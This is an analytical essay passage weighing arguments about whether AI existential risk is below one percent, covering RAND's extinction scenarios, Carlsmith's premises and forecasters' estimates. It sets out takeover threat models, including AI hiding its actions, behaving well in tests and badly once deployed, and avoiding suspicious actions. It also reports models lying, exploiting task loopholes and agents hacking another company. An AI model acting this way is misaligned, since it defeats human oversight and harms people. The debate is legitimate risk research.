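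In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a team of three at RAND, an American research institute, examined whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, setting aside whether it would try. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

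They concluded that AI could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if the warheads were aimed at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The survivors could eventually rebuild.

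The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, over 160 times the XPT's threshold. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate close to 100 percent, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves, while the people running its power stations and data centres were dying. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction and could not rule it out.

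The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic people produce in a year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" but weren't sure what an AI would contribute to it.

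In all three scenarios, the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and a way to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

RAND's work supports the view that extinction would be very difficult to bring about, but it doesn't support any particular probability, because the team didn't estimate one. Vermeer doubts that such estimates help policymakers, and he writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone. The team mostly examined one method at a time, although they noted that a disease wouldn't need to be as deadly if nuclear strikes on the survivors followed. They also considered only methods that people already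 understand. Some XPT forecasters expected a very advanced AI to invent new ones, or to kill people as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, raises a more basic objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that conquerors rarely need to kill many people. In 1940 German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population of nine million, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control in this way could kill off humanity later, by any method and over any length of time. One reader replied that the Observatory should have given a concrete example of how an AI would do it. The Dutch also surrendered to an army that already existed, while an AI would first have to acquire its means of force.

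Still, the objection shows that the argument about logistics covers only extinction and leaves permanent disempowerment open. Raccoons have survived alongside a more intelligent species, but they have no say in what happens to the world. If people ended up in the same position for good, that would be an existential catastrophe by most definitions, even with billions still alive. Someone could fully accept RAND's analysis, put the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent and still put the risk of existential catastrophe at 5 percent.

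### Smaller disasters first

A failed takeover attempt would alert people to the danger. XPT forecasters pointed out that an AI would need to gain control of chip factories, mines and robot production before it could do without people, and that the armed forces of the United States, China, Russia and other countries would try to stop it. Others expected governments to regulate AI successfully and keep it away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. AI could also help with defence, for instance by speeding up vaccine design.

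Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, put the risk at 0.5 percent, largely for reasons like these. He thought people could correct dangerous systems fairly easily with help from other AIs, better cybersecurity and control over computing power. He saw two exceptions: AI might improve explosively, or many systems might work together to deceive people for a long time. Unlike the argument from logistics, this one covers disempowerment as well as extinction, provided people notice they are losing control while they can still act.

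The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports similar confidence from two RAND researchers, Welburn and Kalra. They said that AI was not currently an irreversible threat and pointed to humanity's long history of overcoming challenges. That history is some comfort, but an advanced AI might study people's defences and plan around them, which famines and plagues could not do.

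Garfinkel fairly summarizes Carlsmith's reply in his answers to Open Philanthropy. After an accident, developers may change their methods just enough to prevent a repeat, without making the next generation of systems any safer. They may also keep using systems they know are risky because the benefits are so large. A capable system with bad aims might predict which actions would make people suspicious and avoid them, leaving developers without a small disaster to learn from. In some scenarios, a single mistake is enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

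Suppose the risk would be 10 percent if nobody responded to early failures. To lower it to 0.4 percent, the response would have to prevent 24 out of every 25 catastrophes. This isn't unreasonable, since engineers in some industries have done better than that after early accidents. But it is a strong claim about institutions that would have to act quickly while competing with one another and while the technology keeps changing.

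### Slow adoption and controllable products

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use them and reorganising work around them. Laboratories can invent methods quickly, but the later stages depend on habits, laws and organisations. Factories needed decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, adoption tends to be slower still. Governments and companies would therefore have time to find faults before handing over anything essential to AI.

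Narayanan and Kapoor also expect commercial pressure to help. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some as quickly as possible would be a useless product, and the company would withdraw it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. Besides giving AI better goals, companies can limit its access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, much as they do with other dangerous machinery. LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build AI to pursue the objectives they choose within fixed limits.

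Garfinkel is optimistic for a related reason. Large organisations, not individuals, do the most powerful work today, such as developing a space station. He suspects the AI that replaces them will also consist of many distinct parts working together. If trouble came from how the parts interacted rather than from one system's plans, keeping people involved at key points would be a much more promising safeguard. Carlsmith answered that developers could end up with both an organisation too complicated to understand and individual parts that nobody can interpret.

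Thorstad's criticism of the "singularity hypothesis" also supports the case for gradual change. On this hypothesis, AI improves itself at an accelerating rate until it is many times more intelligent than people. In an October 2025 interview with Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Thorstad said that defenders often retreat to a weaker version in which AI merely keeps improving until it reaches human level. He considers that a different claim that needs its own discussion. But he has some sympathy with people who say that there are reasons to worry about AI that don't depend on accelerating self-improvement. Doubts about such acceleration lower the estimated risk only to the extent that the danger depends on it.

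Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about hospitals and factories, but AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt. Customers also can't reject a product for a fault that appears only when it has far more power, so commercial pressure is less likely to remove such a fault than one they notice today, such as disobedience. A company that causes a worldwide catastrophe suffers only a tiny part of the harm, so it has too little reason to prevent one.

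Slow change can itself be dangerous. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work The Debrief describes, argues that damage from AI could accumulate until some critical event causes an irreversible collapse. She sees no inherent reason to think this less likely than a sudden takeover, though she says the idea needs more support. Even if companies' products were perfectly obedient at every stage, people might hand over so much control that they could never take it back. The argument from gradual development is therefore stronger against sudden extinction than against slow, voluntary disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability for either, since they think such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

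### The company the argument keeps

Sceptics also distrust the source of the arguments, many of which came from a small community linked to effective altruism. Its members read one another's work and often make careers of trying to prevent the danger they describe. Thorstad told Haimes that people kept asking him to answer forum posts, chat messages and blogs, when he wanted to respond to peer-reviewed work in good journals. He also thinks these arguments have led the movement to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more away from charities that can save a life for about $5,000.

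Thorstad's experience with journals is evidence of a gap in opinion between the community and other academics. He reports that when leading journals reject his critical papers, the most common reason is that referees or editors find the positions he criticises too poor to deserve a response. This suggests that many philosophers give the arguments even less credit than he does, but it could also mean that few people outside the community have examined them closely.

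A person's motives and friends don't make their argument wrong, and both sides have financial incentives. Haimes estimated that about $180 million went to AI safety in 2024, compared with $150 billion of private investment in AI companies, whose owners would prefer the risk to be small. The concern has also spread well beyond its original community. In his paper, Thorstad himself names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most respected researchers in AI, among the people who are seriously worried.

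The last argument is that people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, for religious reasons and later because of overpopulation, nuclear war and climate change, and it hasn't ended. Because of the anthropic shadow, nobody would be alive to see a prediction of extinction come true. But many of these predictions were of famines or collapses that would have left plenty of witnesses, and most of those failed too. This record is a good reason to discount new warnings, whoever makes them.

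It is harder to say how much to discount such warnings. Dividing Toby Ord's estimate of 10 percent by five, because prophets of doom are usually wrong, gives 2 percent. Getting below one percent requires dividing by more than ten, and reaching Thorstad's figure requires dividing by 500,000. A history of failed prophecies can't justify that last discount by itself, because people haven't made nearly enough prophecies to show that fewer than one in 500,000 comes true.

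## The case that one percent is too low

A forecaster who puts the risk below one percent is more than 99 percent confident that AI will not cause an existential catastrophe. People who favour a higher figure doubt that so much confidence is justified, because the AI systems in question have not been built yet and nobody can reliably check the goals of those that already exist.

### Who has to justify their confidence

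Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) put the risk by 2070 at 5 percent. In the comments under the report, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that this meant being about 95 percent sure of no disaster, and that a 5 percent forecast is as bold as a 95 percent one. He also argued that if a world where catastrophe was likely would look much like the present one, there was no basis for a low number.

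Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that "X happens" and "X doesn't happen" are not symmetrical when X is a specific event. Most events as specific as "humans build an AI that outmanoeuvres them and takes power for good" never occur, so doubting one requires no special evidence. Someone who gave even odds to each of ten unrelated stories about the end of civilisation this century would be 99.9 percent sure that at least one would come true.

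But as Christiano went on to say, people consider this story because of a particular argument, so they should discuss how likely that argument is to be right. If a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance if the argument is sound and almost no chance otherwise, she has to be more than 98 percent sure that the argument is unsound to stay below one percent. Thorstad concludes that the argument's leading defences fail to establish what they need to, which is a weaker claim than that the argument is almost certainly unsound.

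Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, answered Bensinger's question about evidence. If doom were likely, he would expect people to pursue money and power far more single-mindedly and hardly ever take holidays. He would also expect nuclear war to have followed the Second World War, and planes to crash much more often. The examples about ambition are weak evidence about AI, which need not resemble people. Those about war and air safety are more useful, because people will have to cooperate and learn from accidents to keep AI safe.

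Carlsmith took Bensinger's objection seriously but didn't find it decisive. In his reply under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he imagined a man called Bob who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. The world might look exactly as it does now if Bob's next prediction were true, but it would still be sensible to doubt it. Carlsmith would raise his estimate if a body of experts as established as climate scientists, with models as good as theirs, agreed on a higher one. He would also raise it if a higher estimate came from a group with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades ahead.

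Bensinger supported his argument by quoting an essay about the physicist Enrico Fermi, who gave only a 10 percent chance that splitting uranium would release the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. According to the essay, nothing in the physics of the time justified such a low figure. The case shows that caution about momentous claims can mislead good scientists, but it can't show how often this happens, since people remember Fermi's doubt because the chain reaction worked.

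*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a more modest argument. It assumes only a 1 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it. That may be enough to justify precautions, but the 1 percent is the chance that the technology arrives, and the chance of a catastrophe could be much lower. One commenter suggested that a 25 percent chance of human-level AI over the next hundred years would not be an extraordinary claim. If that figure is right, the century's risk is below one percent only if the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists is less than 4 percent.

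### Carlsmith's six premises

The most detailed case for a higher number is Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the full report that Thorstad and the others reviewed. Carlsmith begins by observing that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, mainly because humans are more intelligent. He calls this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but don't control the fate of mice, and they had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI they build.

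His main concern is that a capable system with bad aims would be an opponent. An AI that needed power to achieve its aims might try to spread and to outwit the people containing it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to do either.

Carlsmith's argument has six premises. He gives a 65 percent probability to the first, that it will be feasible by 2070 to build capable AI that plans. He means systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that understand what gaining power would let them do. He puts the probability of strong incentives to build them at 80 percent. His main reason for doubt is that collections of specialised programs might do the same work without any overall plan.

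The third premise, about how hard it is to make such systems safe, gets a probability of 40 percent. Developers choose systems that perform well on tests, but they don't directly control or understand the objectives behind those results. But training hard against visible power-seeking might work well, and a system that hides its aims has to fool people who are looking for hidden aims.

Carlsmith gives 65 percent to the fourth premise, that such systems will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Earlier accidents might teach developers to prevent this, but he expects the less responsible ones to take risks and the others to feel pressure to follow. The fifth premise, complete disempowerment, gets 40 percent, and the sixth, that this would be an existential catastrophe, gets 95 percent. The product is

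0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent.

Carlsmith's first four numbers multiply to a 13.5 percent chance of a trillion-dollar failure by 2070. He thought people would more likely than not recover from such a failure.

He would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit the premises. The total leaves out other existential risks from AI, such as people using it to seize power. In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen above 10 percent.

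Carlsmith describes all these numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent; in the 2021 draft, the low end was 0.1 percent. His best guess varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He was also generally doubtful about such specific visions of the future, and noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

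### Where the reviewers disagree

Of the 12 individual reviewers whose figures Open Philanthropy published, four put the risk below one percent and eight put it above. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so the count is weak evidence of who is right, but the reviewers' answers on each premise show where they disagree. The table includes the philosophers Christian Tarsney and Ben Levinstein, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. It also includes the median answers of 21 superforecasters who answered the same questions in 2023 for Good Judgment, a forecasting company. All figures are percentages, and the overall estimates need not equal the product of the estimates for each premise.

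| Forecaster | Feasible by 2070 | Incentives | Safety much harder | $1 trillion failure | Humanity loses power | Existential catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
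| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to powerful AI arriving, to companies wanting it and to safety being difficult. But they were far more optimistic about people's ability to recover, giving a 5 percent chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into a permanent loss of power, against his 40 percent. The same confidence that people will correct failures appears throughout the sceptics' case. Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how much weight to give their numbers on such long-range questions.

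Kokotajlo and Nate Soares were much less confident that people would correct course. Kokotajlo thought there were many ways to miss out on useful warnings, and that institutions would respond poorly to the ones they got. Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5 percent but called that figure "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His own estimate was above 77 percent. He thought there was only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could do enormous damage and people could still stop it, so a large but survivable disaster might never come.

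Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimates show how much a low figure can depend on values. He gave three premises the same probabilities as Carlsmith did, but gave only 50 percent to the claim that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. He thought the AI systems' values might be only slightly off, or even better than human ones. Without the premise about catastrophe, his numbers give a 1.04 percent chance that humanity permanently loses power by 2070. Someone who regards any such loss as an existential catastrophe could accept all his other forecasts and still put the risk above one percent.

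Aschenbrenner's and Ben Garfinkel's low totals also depend on timing. Aschenbrenner gave a 25 percent chance to the first premise, that powerful AI arrives by 2070, and Garfinkel gave it 30 percent. If its arrival by then were certain and their other answers stayed the same, Aschenbrenner's total would rise to about 2.1 percent and Garfinkel's to about 1.4 percent. Carlsmith's would rise to 7.9 percent, while Thorstad's would still be about 1 in 3 million because almost none of his optimism is about timing. After the progress of 2025 and 2026, odds of 25 or 30 percent by 2070 look much too low. However, Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's other answers might change too, because early arrival leaves less time for safety research while giving researchers real systems to study.

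### Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord has explained that his 10 percent estimate combines roughly a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with an 80 percent chance that humanity then survives and stays in charge of its future. That leaves a 20 percent chance of failure, and half of 20 percent is 10 percent.

Ord covers a longer period than Carlsmith and doesn't split the danger into premises. His estimate is therefore less open to the objection that listing many steps lowers the total, but it gives critics less to examine. The 20 percent risk if such AI arrives is a judgment about the whole problem, with no further calculation behind it. To get a total below one percent, someone who accepts Ord's timing has to believe that humanity is more than 98 percent likely to come through safely if such AI arrives. If its arrival this century is 90 percent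 likely, the required confidence rises to almost 99 percent, and Ord's 20 percent would give a total risk of 18 percent.

### What recent failures show

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is difficult for developers to control the goals of their systems. A modern AI system gets its behaviour from an automated process, rather than from engineers writing it line by line. The process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Researchers can sometimes link patterns in the weights to particular behaviour, but nobody can edit the weights by hand to give the system a chosen goal.

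The results are imperfect. Users can still craft requests that draw out answers developers tried to prevent. Models exploit loopholes in their tasks instead of doing what people intended, and sometimes lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to stop them. Scher and her or his colleagues

 argue that companies which can't solve these easier problems are unlikely to solve the harder ones in time. They also point to the pace of progress. Within about five years, AI went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. Some independent experts' median dates for AI automating AI research fall between 2028 and 2033, and after that the next advances could come within months or a few years.

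Developers' preparations don't offer much reassurance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven companies in summer 2025 for their readiness to handle existential dangers. Anthropic got a D, Google DeepMind a D minus and the other five an F. The institute campaigns on AI risk and the grades reflect its standards, but the companies were aiming to build human-level AI within a decade.

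None of this is direct evidence of a permanent catastrophe. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. He argues that neither this nor any known case of a system learning the wrong goal shows anything close to the indifference to people that he thinks a takeover would require.

How much small failures should change a forecaster's estimate depends on how likely she thought they were in a safe world. Suppose she starts at 0.5 percent and thinks that agents would certainly exceed their instructions in a world heading for catastrophe. If she thought this was also 80 percent likely in a safe world, seeing it happen would raise her estimate only to about 0.6 percent. If she thought it was only 25 percent likely in a safe world, her estimate would rise to about 2 percent. Recent misbehaviour should therefore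 raise the estimates of people who expected obedient products much more than those of people who, like Thorstad, always expected somewhat faulty goals.

Good behaviour is hard to interpret too. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists several preconditions for danger, including that some systems know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well while developers test it and badly once it is in use. Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term aims might keep behaving well for years after its release, until seizing power became worth the risk. But if a forecaster treats an agent's lies as evidence of risk and raises her estimate, she has to lower it at least slightly when agents behave honestly.

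Whether small failures lead to permanent ones depends on whether people fix the cause. Carlsmith worries that safer methods may be more expensive or perform worse, so careful developers would fall behind careless ones. Companies could then watch failures grow worse without stopping. If they adopt the safer methods after early accidents, today's failures will have made a catastrophe less likely. The incidents so far are compatible with both outcomes.

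### The people closest to the technology

Several leading AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told BBC radio in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20 percent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". They also cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent.

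Only Hinton's figure is clearly about extinction. Amodei's range could include disasters from which humanity recovers, so it doesn't imply an existential risk of 10 percent.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, puts the chance that advanced AI destroys the entire future of the human species in double digits. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, and the work made him more pessimistic. The plan depends on the problem being easier than expected, or on weaker AI systems solving it quickly. People would struggle to check those systems' work, and some of the systems might be trying to undermine it. He doesn't think any developer has an adequate plan.

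Sceptics can reply that an executive who calls AI a threat to civilisation is also advertising how powerful the company's product is, and might welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But such warnings can also frighten customers and invite restrictions on the company itself. Commercial motive explains Hinton's estimate even less well, because he had left Google by the time he gave it.

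Carlsmith openly discusses the pressures on his judgment, including his salary and shares at Anthropic and his like-minded colleagues. More than three years before he joined the company, his estimate was already above 10 percent, so the job can't explain it. But he was then working for a foundation that funds efforts to reduce the risk, so he wasn't a neutral observer then either.

People who work on AI safety are a selected group in the same way. In the 2021 discussion, Bensinger recalled guessing that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations put the chance of a disaster above 10 percent. Shah offered to bet against this, and a survey followed. One commenter summed up the results as an average of about 30 percent. Another pointed out that people who find a catastrophe likely are more inclined to enter the field, which would make the field's average estimate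 too high. The same commenter added that early entrants might instead be unusually good at spotting danger. Either explanation is consistent with the survey results.

Expertise in machine learning also covers only part of the question. Hinton and Bengio know how AI systems learn, but they have no special training in how governments, companies and armies would respond, which a forecast of catastrophe also depends on. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with both of them, considers AI less dangerous than asteroids. Their knowledge of machine learning can't settle the question, since the three of them disagree so widely.

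Experts' higher estimates may still be a reason for sceptics to raise their own. A commenter under *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argued that anyone can misjudge an argument, so people who disagree with credible experts should move at least part of the way towards them. Another replied that the number of experts and their credentials aren't enough, since far more professors believe in Hinduism than in the imminent arrival of human-level AI. Climate scientists deserve deference because their field has tested methods, which forecasters of AI catastrophe lack.

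A sceptic who defers even a little to more worried experts can end up with an estimate above one percent. Suppose she puts the risk at 0.1 percent but gives a one-in-ten chance that Hinton's lower figure of 10 percent is correct. Her overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.09 percent. Someone who starts at 10 percent and gives the sceptic's figure the same one-in-ten chance drops only to 9.01 percent. To stay below one percent, the sceptic has to be more than 90 percent sure that the worried experts are wrong, as well as confident in her own reasoning.

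## The case that no such number is reliable enough to use

A sceptic who gives some weight to Geoffrey Hinton's 10 percent estimate assumes that it has some basis, but Hinton himself is less sure. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him telling the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no published estimate, high or low, is reliable enough for governments to use. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they don't object to academics or companies trying to estimate this one. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes an explanation, unlike someone who publishes odds on a horse race, and that it shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that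 reasonable people can reject. So a policymaker who relies on a probability has to be able to explain where it came from.

### Three possible grounds

A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to past frequencies, deriving it from a model of how the world works, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgment.

To estimate a risk from past frequencies, a forecaster must choose a reference class, the set of past cases to count. A car insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. Its estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on the data, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. When no country had ever left the euro, a forecaster could have classed a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, thinks reference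 classes are still useful for such events. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction caused by AI is far less like anything in the past than those events are.

People have proposed animal extinctions as a reference class for human extinction, and the Industrial Revolution as one for the changes AI might bring. The choice of reference class can greatly change the estimate, as a rough calculation shows. The mathematician Laplace estimated the chance of something that has never happened by adding two imagined cases to the record, one in which it happens and one in which it doesn't. Humanity has survived at least 2,000 centuries, so his rule gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance, or 0.05 percent, of extinction in the next century. If we instead count the two great technological revolutions humanity has survived, in farming and in industry, the rule gives a 1 in 4 chance, or 25 percent, of extinction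 in a third. Both estimates use the same rule and the same fact of human survival, but the second depends mostly on the imagined cases because there are only two real ones.

The extinctions of large mammals after humans arrived are a good guide to the risk from AI only if AI becomes a rival that people can't control, and whether it will is what the forecaster is trying to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that none of the proposed comparisons provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

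The case against using any such number was easier to make in 2024. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. Forecasters can count such incidents, but nobody has observed how often they grow into a permanent loss of control.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a thief is searching six plaster busts for a jewel. Holmes can put the chance of catching him at exactly two thirds because he has worked out everything about the thief's behaviour except which bust holds the jewel. Asteroid impacts are the closest real example. Scientists have observed thousands of small ones, so they can work out how quickly impacts become rarer with size and extend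 the pattern to sizes nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's farming.

Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it needs as much as the brain, and they also had to assume how much computing the brain does. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI. Joe Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises, which looks more like a model, but each probability is a judgment, so the product also rests on judgment.

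A forecaster with neither a reference class nor a model has only judgment to rely on, whether or not they admit it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the XPT, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. A quarter of the superforecasters' estimates were 1 percent or more, and another quarter were indistinguishable from zero on a graph. The written reasons contained no hidden expertise that might explain the numbers. One suggestion was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

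A good track record doesn't solve the problem either. If someone who was excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because the two subjects have so little in common. A forecaster can also greatly overestimate the probability of very rare events without it showing in their score.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar lesson from the disagreement, saying in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The article compares the superforecasters' 0.38 percent with a 30.5 percent estimate from nine forecasters in 2023. But the larger figure was for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, so some of the gap reflects a difference in the question. Disagreement this wide does mean that many forecasters are far from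 the right answer, but some may still be closer than others, and Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters probably are.

Narayanan and Kapoor aren't entirely neutral either. They describe at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk, citing self-selection and circles in which a high estimate shows commitment to the cause. They acknowledge that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate it, but leave those out because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Where the burden of proof lies can't show whether the estimates are too high. They say the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, but the same lack of evidence means the figures may also be far too low.

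### A range instead of a number

Someone who thinks no exact figure is justified might still be confident that the risk is between one in 100,000 and 10 percent. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. She has no single fair price for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the event happens. She would buy the ticket for less than one cent and sell it for more than $100, but at prices in between she has no reason to do either.

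A range can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a safety measure would remove one hundredth of the risk, whatever its size, and a government is willing to pay $1 million for each life saved. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the measure would save an average of 800 lives if the risk is one in 100,000, and eight million if it is 10 percent. The measure is therefore worth between $800 million and $8 trillion.

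| Cost of the measure | Worth it at 1 in 100,000? | Worth it at 10 percent? | What the range settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Yes | Yes | Adopt it |
| $100 billion | No | Yes | Nothing |
| $20 trillion | No | No | Reject it |

The $100 billion measure breaks even at a risk of 0.125 percent, so the government would need to know where in the range the risk lies. The range also doesn't show whether the risk is below one percent.

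This range can settle some comparisons. Rowe and Beard point out that ranking dangers takes less precision than predicting them, and that an agreed upper or lower bound may be enough for people to agree that a risk matters. They estimate the risk from asteroids at about 1 in 100,000 per century, and by that estimate anyone who accepts this range for AI should consider it at least as great a threat.

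Rowe and Beard also warn that policymakers and journalists tend to turn a range back into a single number, often the one in the middle. The middle of this range is about 5 percent by the arithmetic mean but 0.1 percent by the geometric mean. Other readers see a wide range, decide that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that put the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001 and 7 percent. They argue that such a high upper end is a reason to pay more attention.

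Ranges can be as arbitrary as exact numbers, since someone has to choose where they end. In the example, small changes to the ends don't affect the decisions. The $100 million measure is worth adopting as long as the lower end stays above 1.25 in a million. But a range that included David Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million would no longer support the measure, and one that went up to Eli Lifland's 30 percent would no longer rule out spending $20 trillion. Including every sincere opinion would stretch the range from zero to 99 percent, which would settle almost no decisions. To get a useful range, someone has to decide which opinions are unreasonable, and that takes much the same judgment as choosing a number. Ranges still have an advantage, because some decisions come out the same wherever sensible people put the ends.

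The table also depends on the assumption that the measure works. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that for AI it isn't even clear what "no measure" would mean. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on what people do until they try to deflect it, so scientists can calculate the danger and then the benefit of acting. AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so there is no clear baseline for measuring a policy's effect. If a policy increased the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI development would, a higher probability of catastrophe would be a stronger reason to reject it.

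### Stating a number and refusing one

Ezra Karger, one of the XPT's organisers, commented on a draft of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Two months after it appeared, he defended such forecasts in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He mainly argues that policy already depends on them. When legislators hold a hearing on the dangers of AI, they assume the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely say how large they think it is. If people publish their numbers, others can see where they disagree. Karger, also an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares this to the surveys of expected inflation that American economists have run since the 1960s.

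The comparison is weak because economists later find out what inflation was and can check the forecasts. Karger concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Most of the evidence about good forecasting comes from questions where the true probability is between 20 and 80 percent. Karger also accepts that officials find it hard to rely on an unexplained number from a group of strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point.

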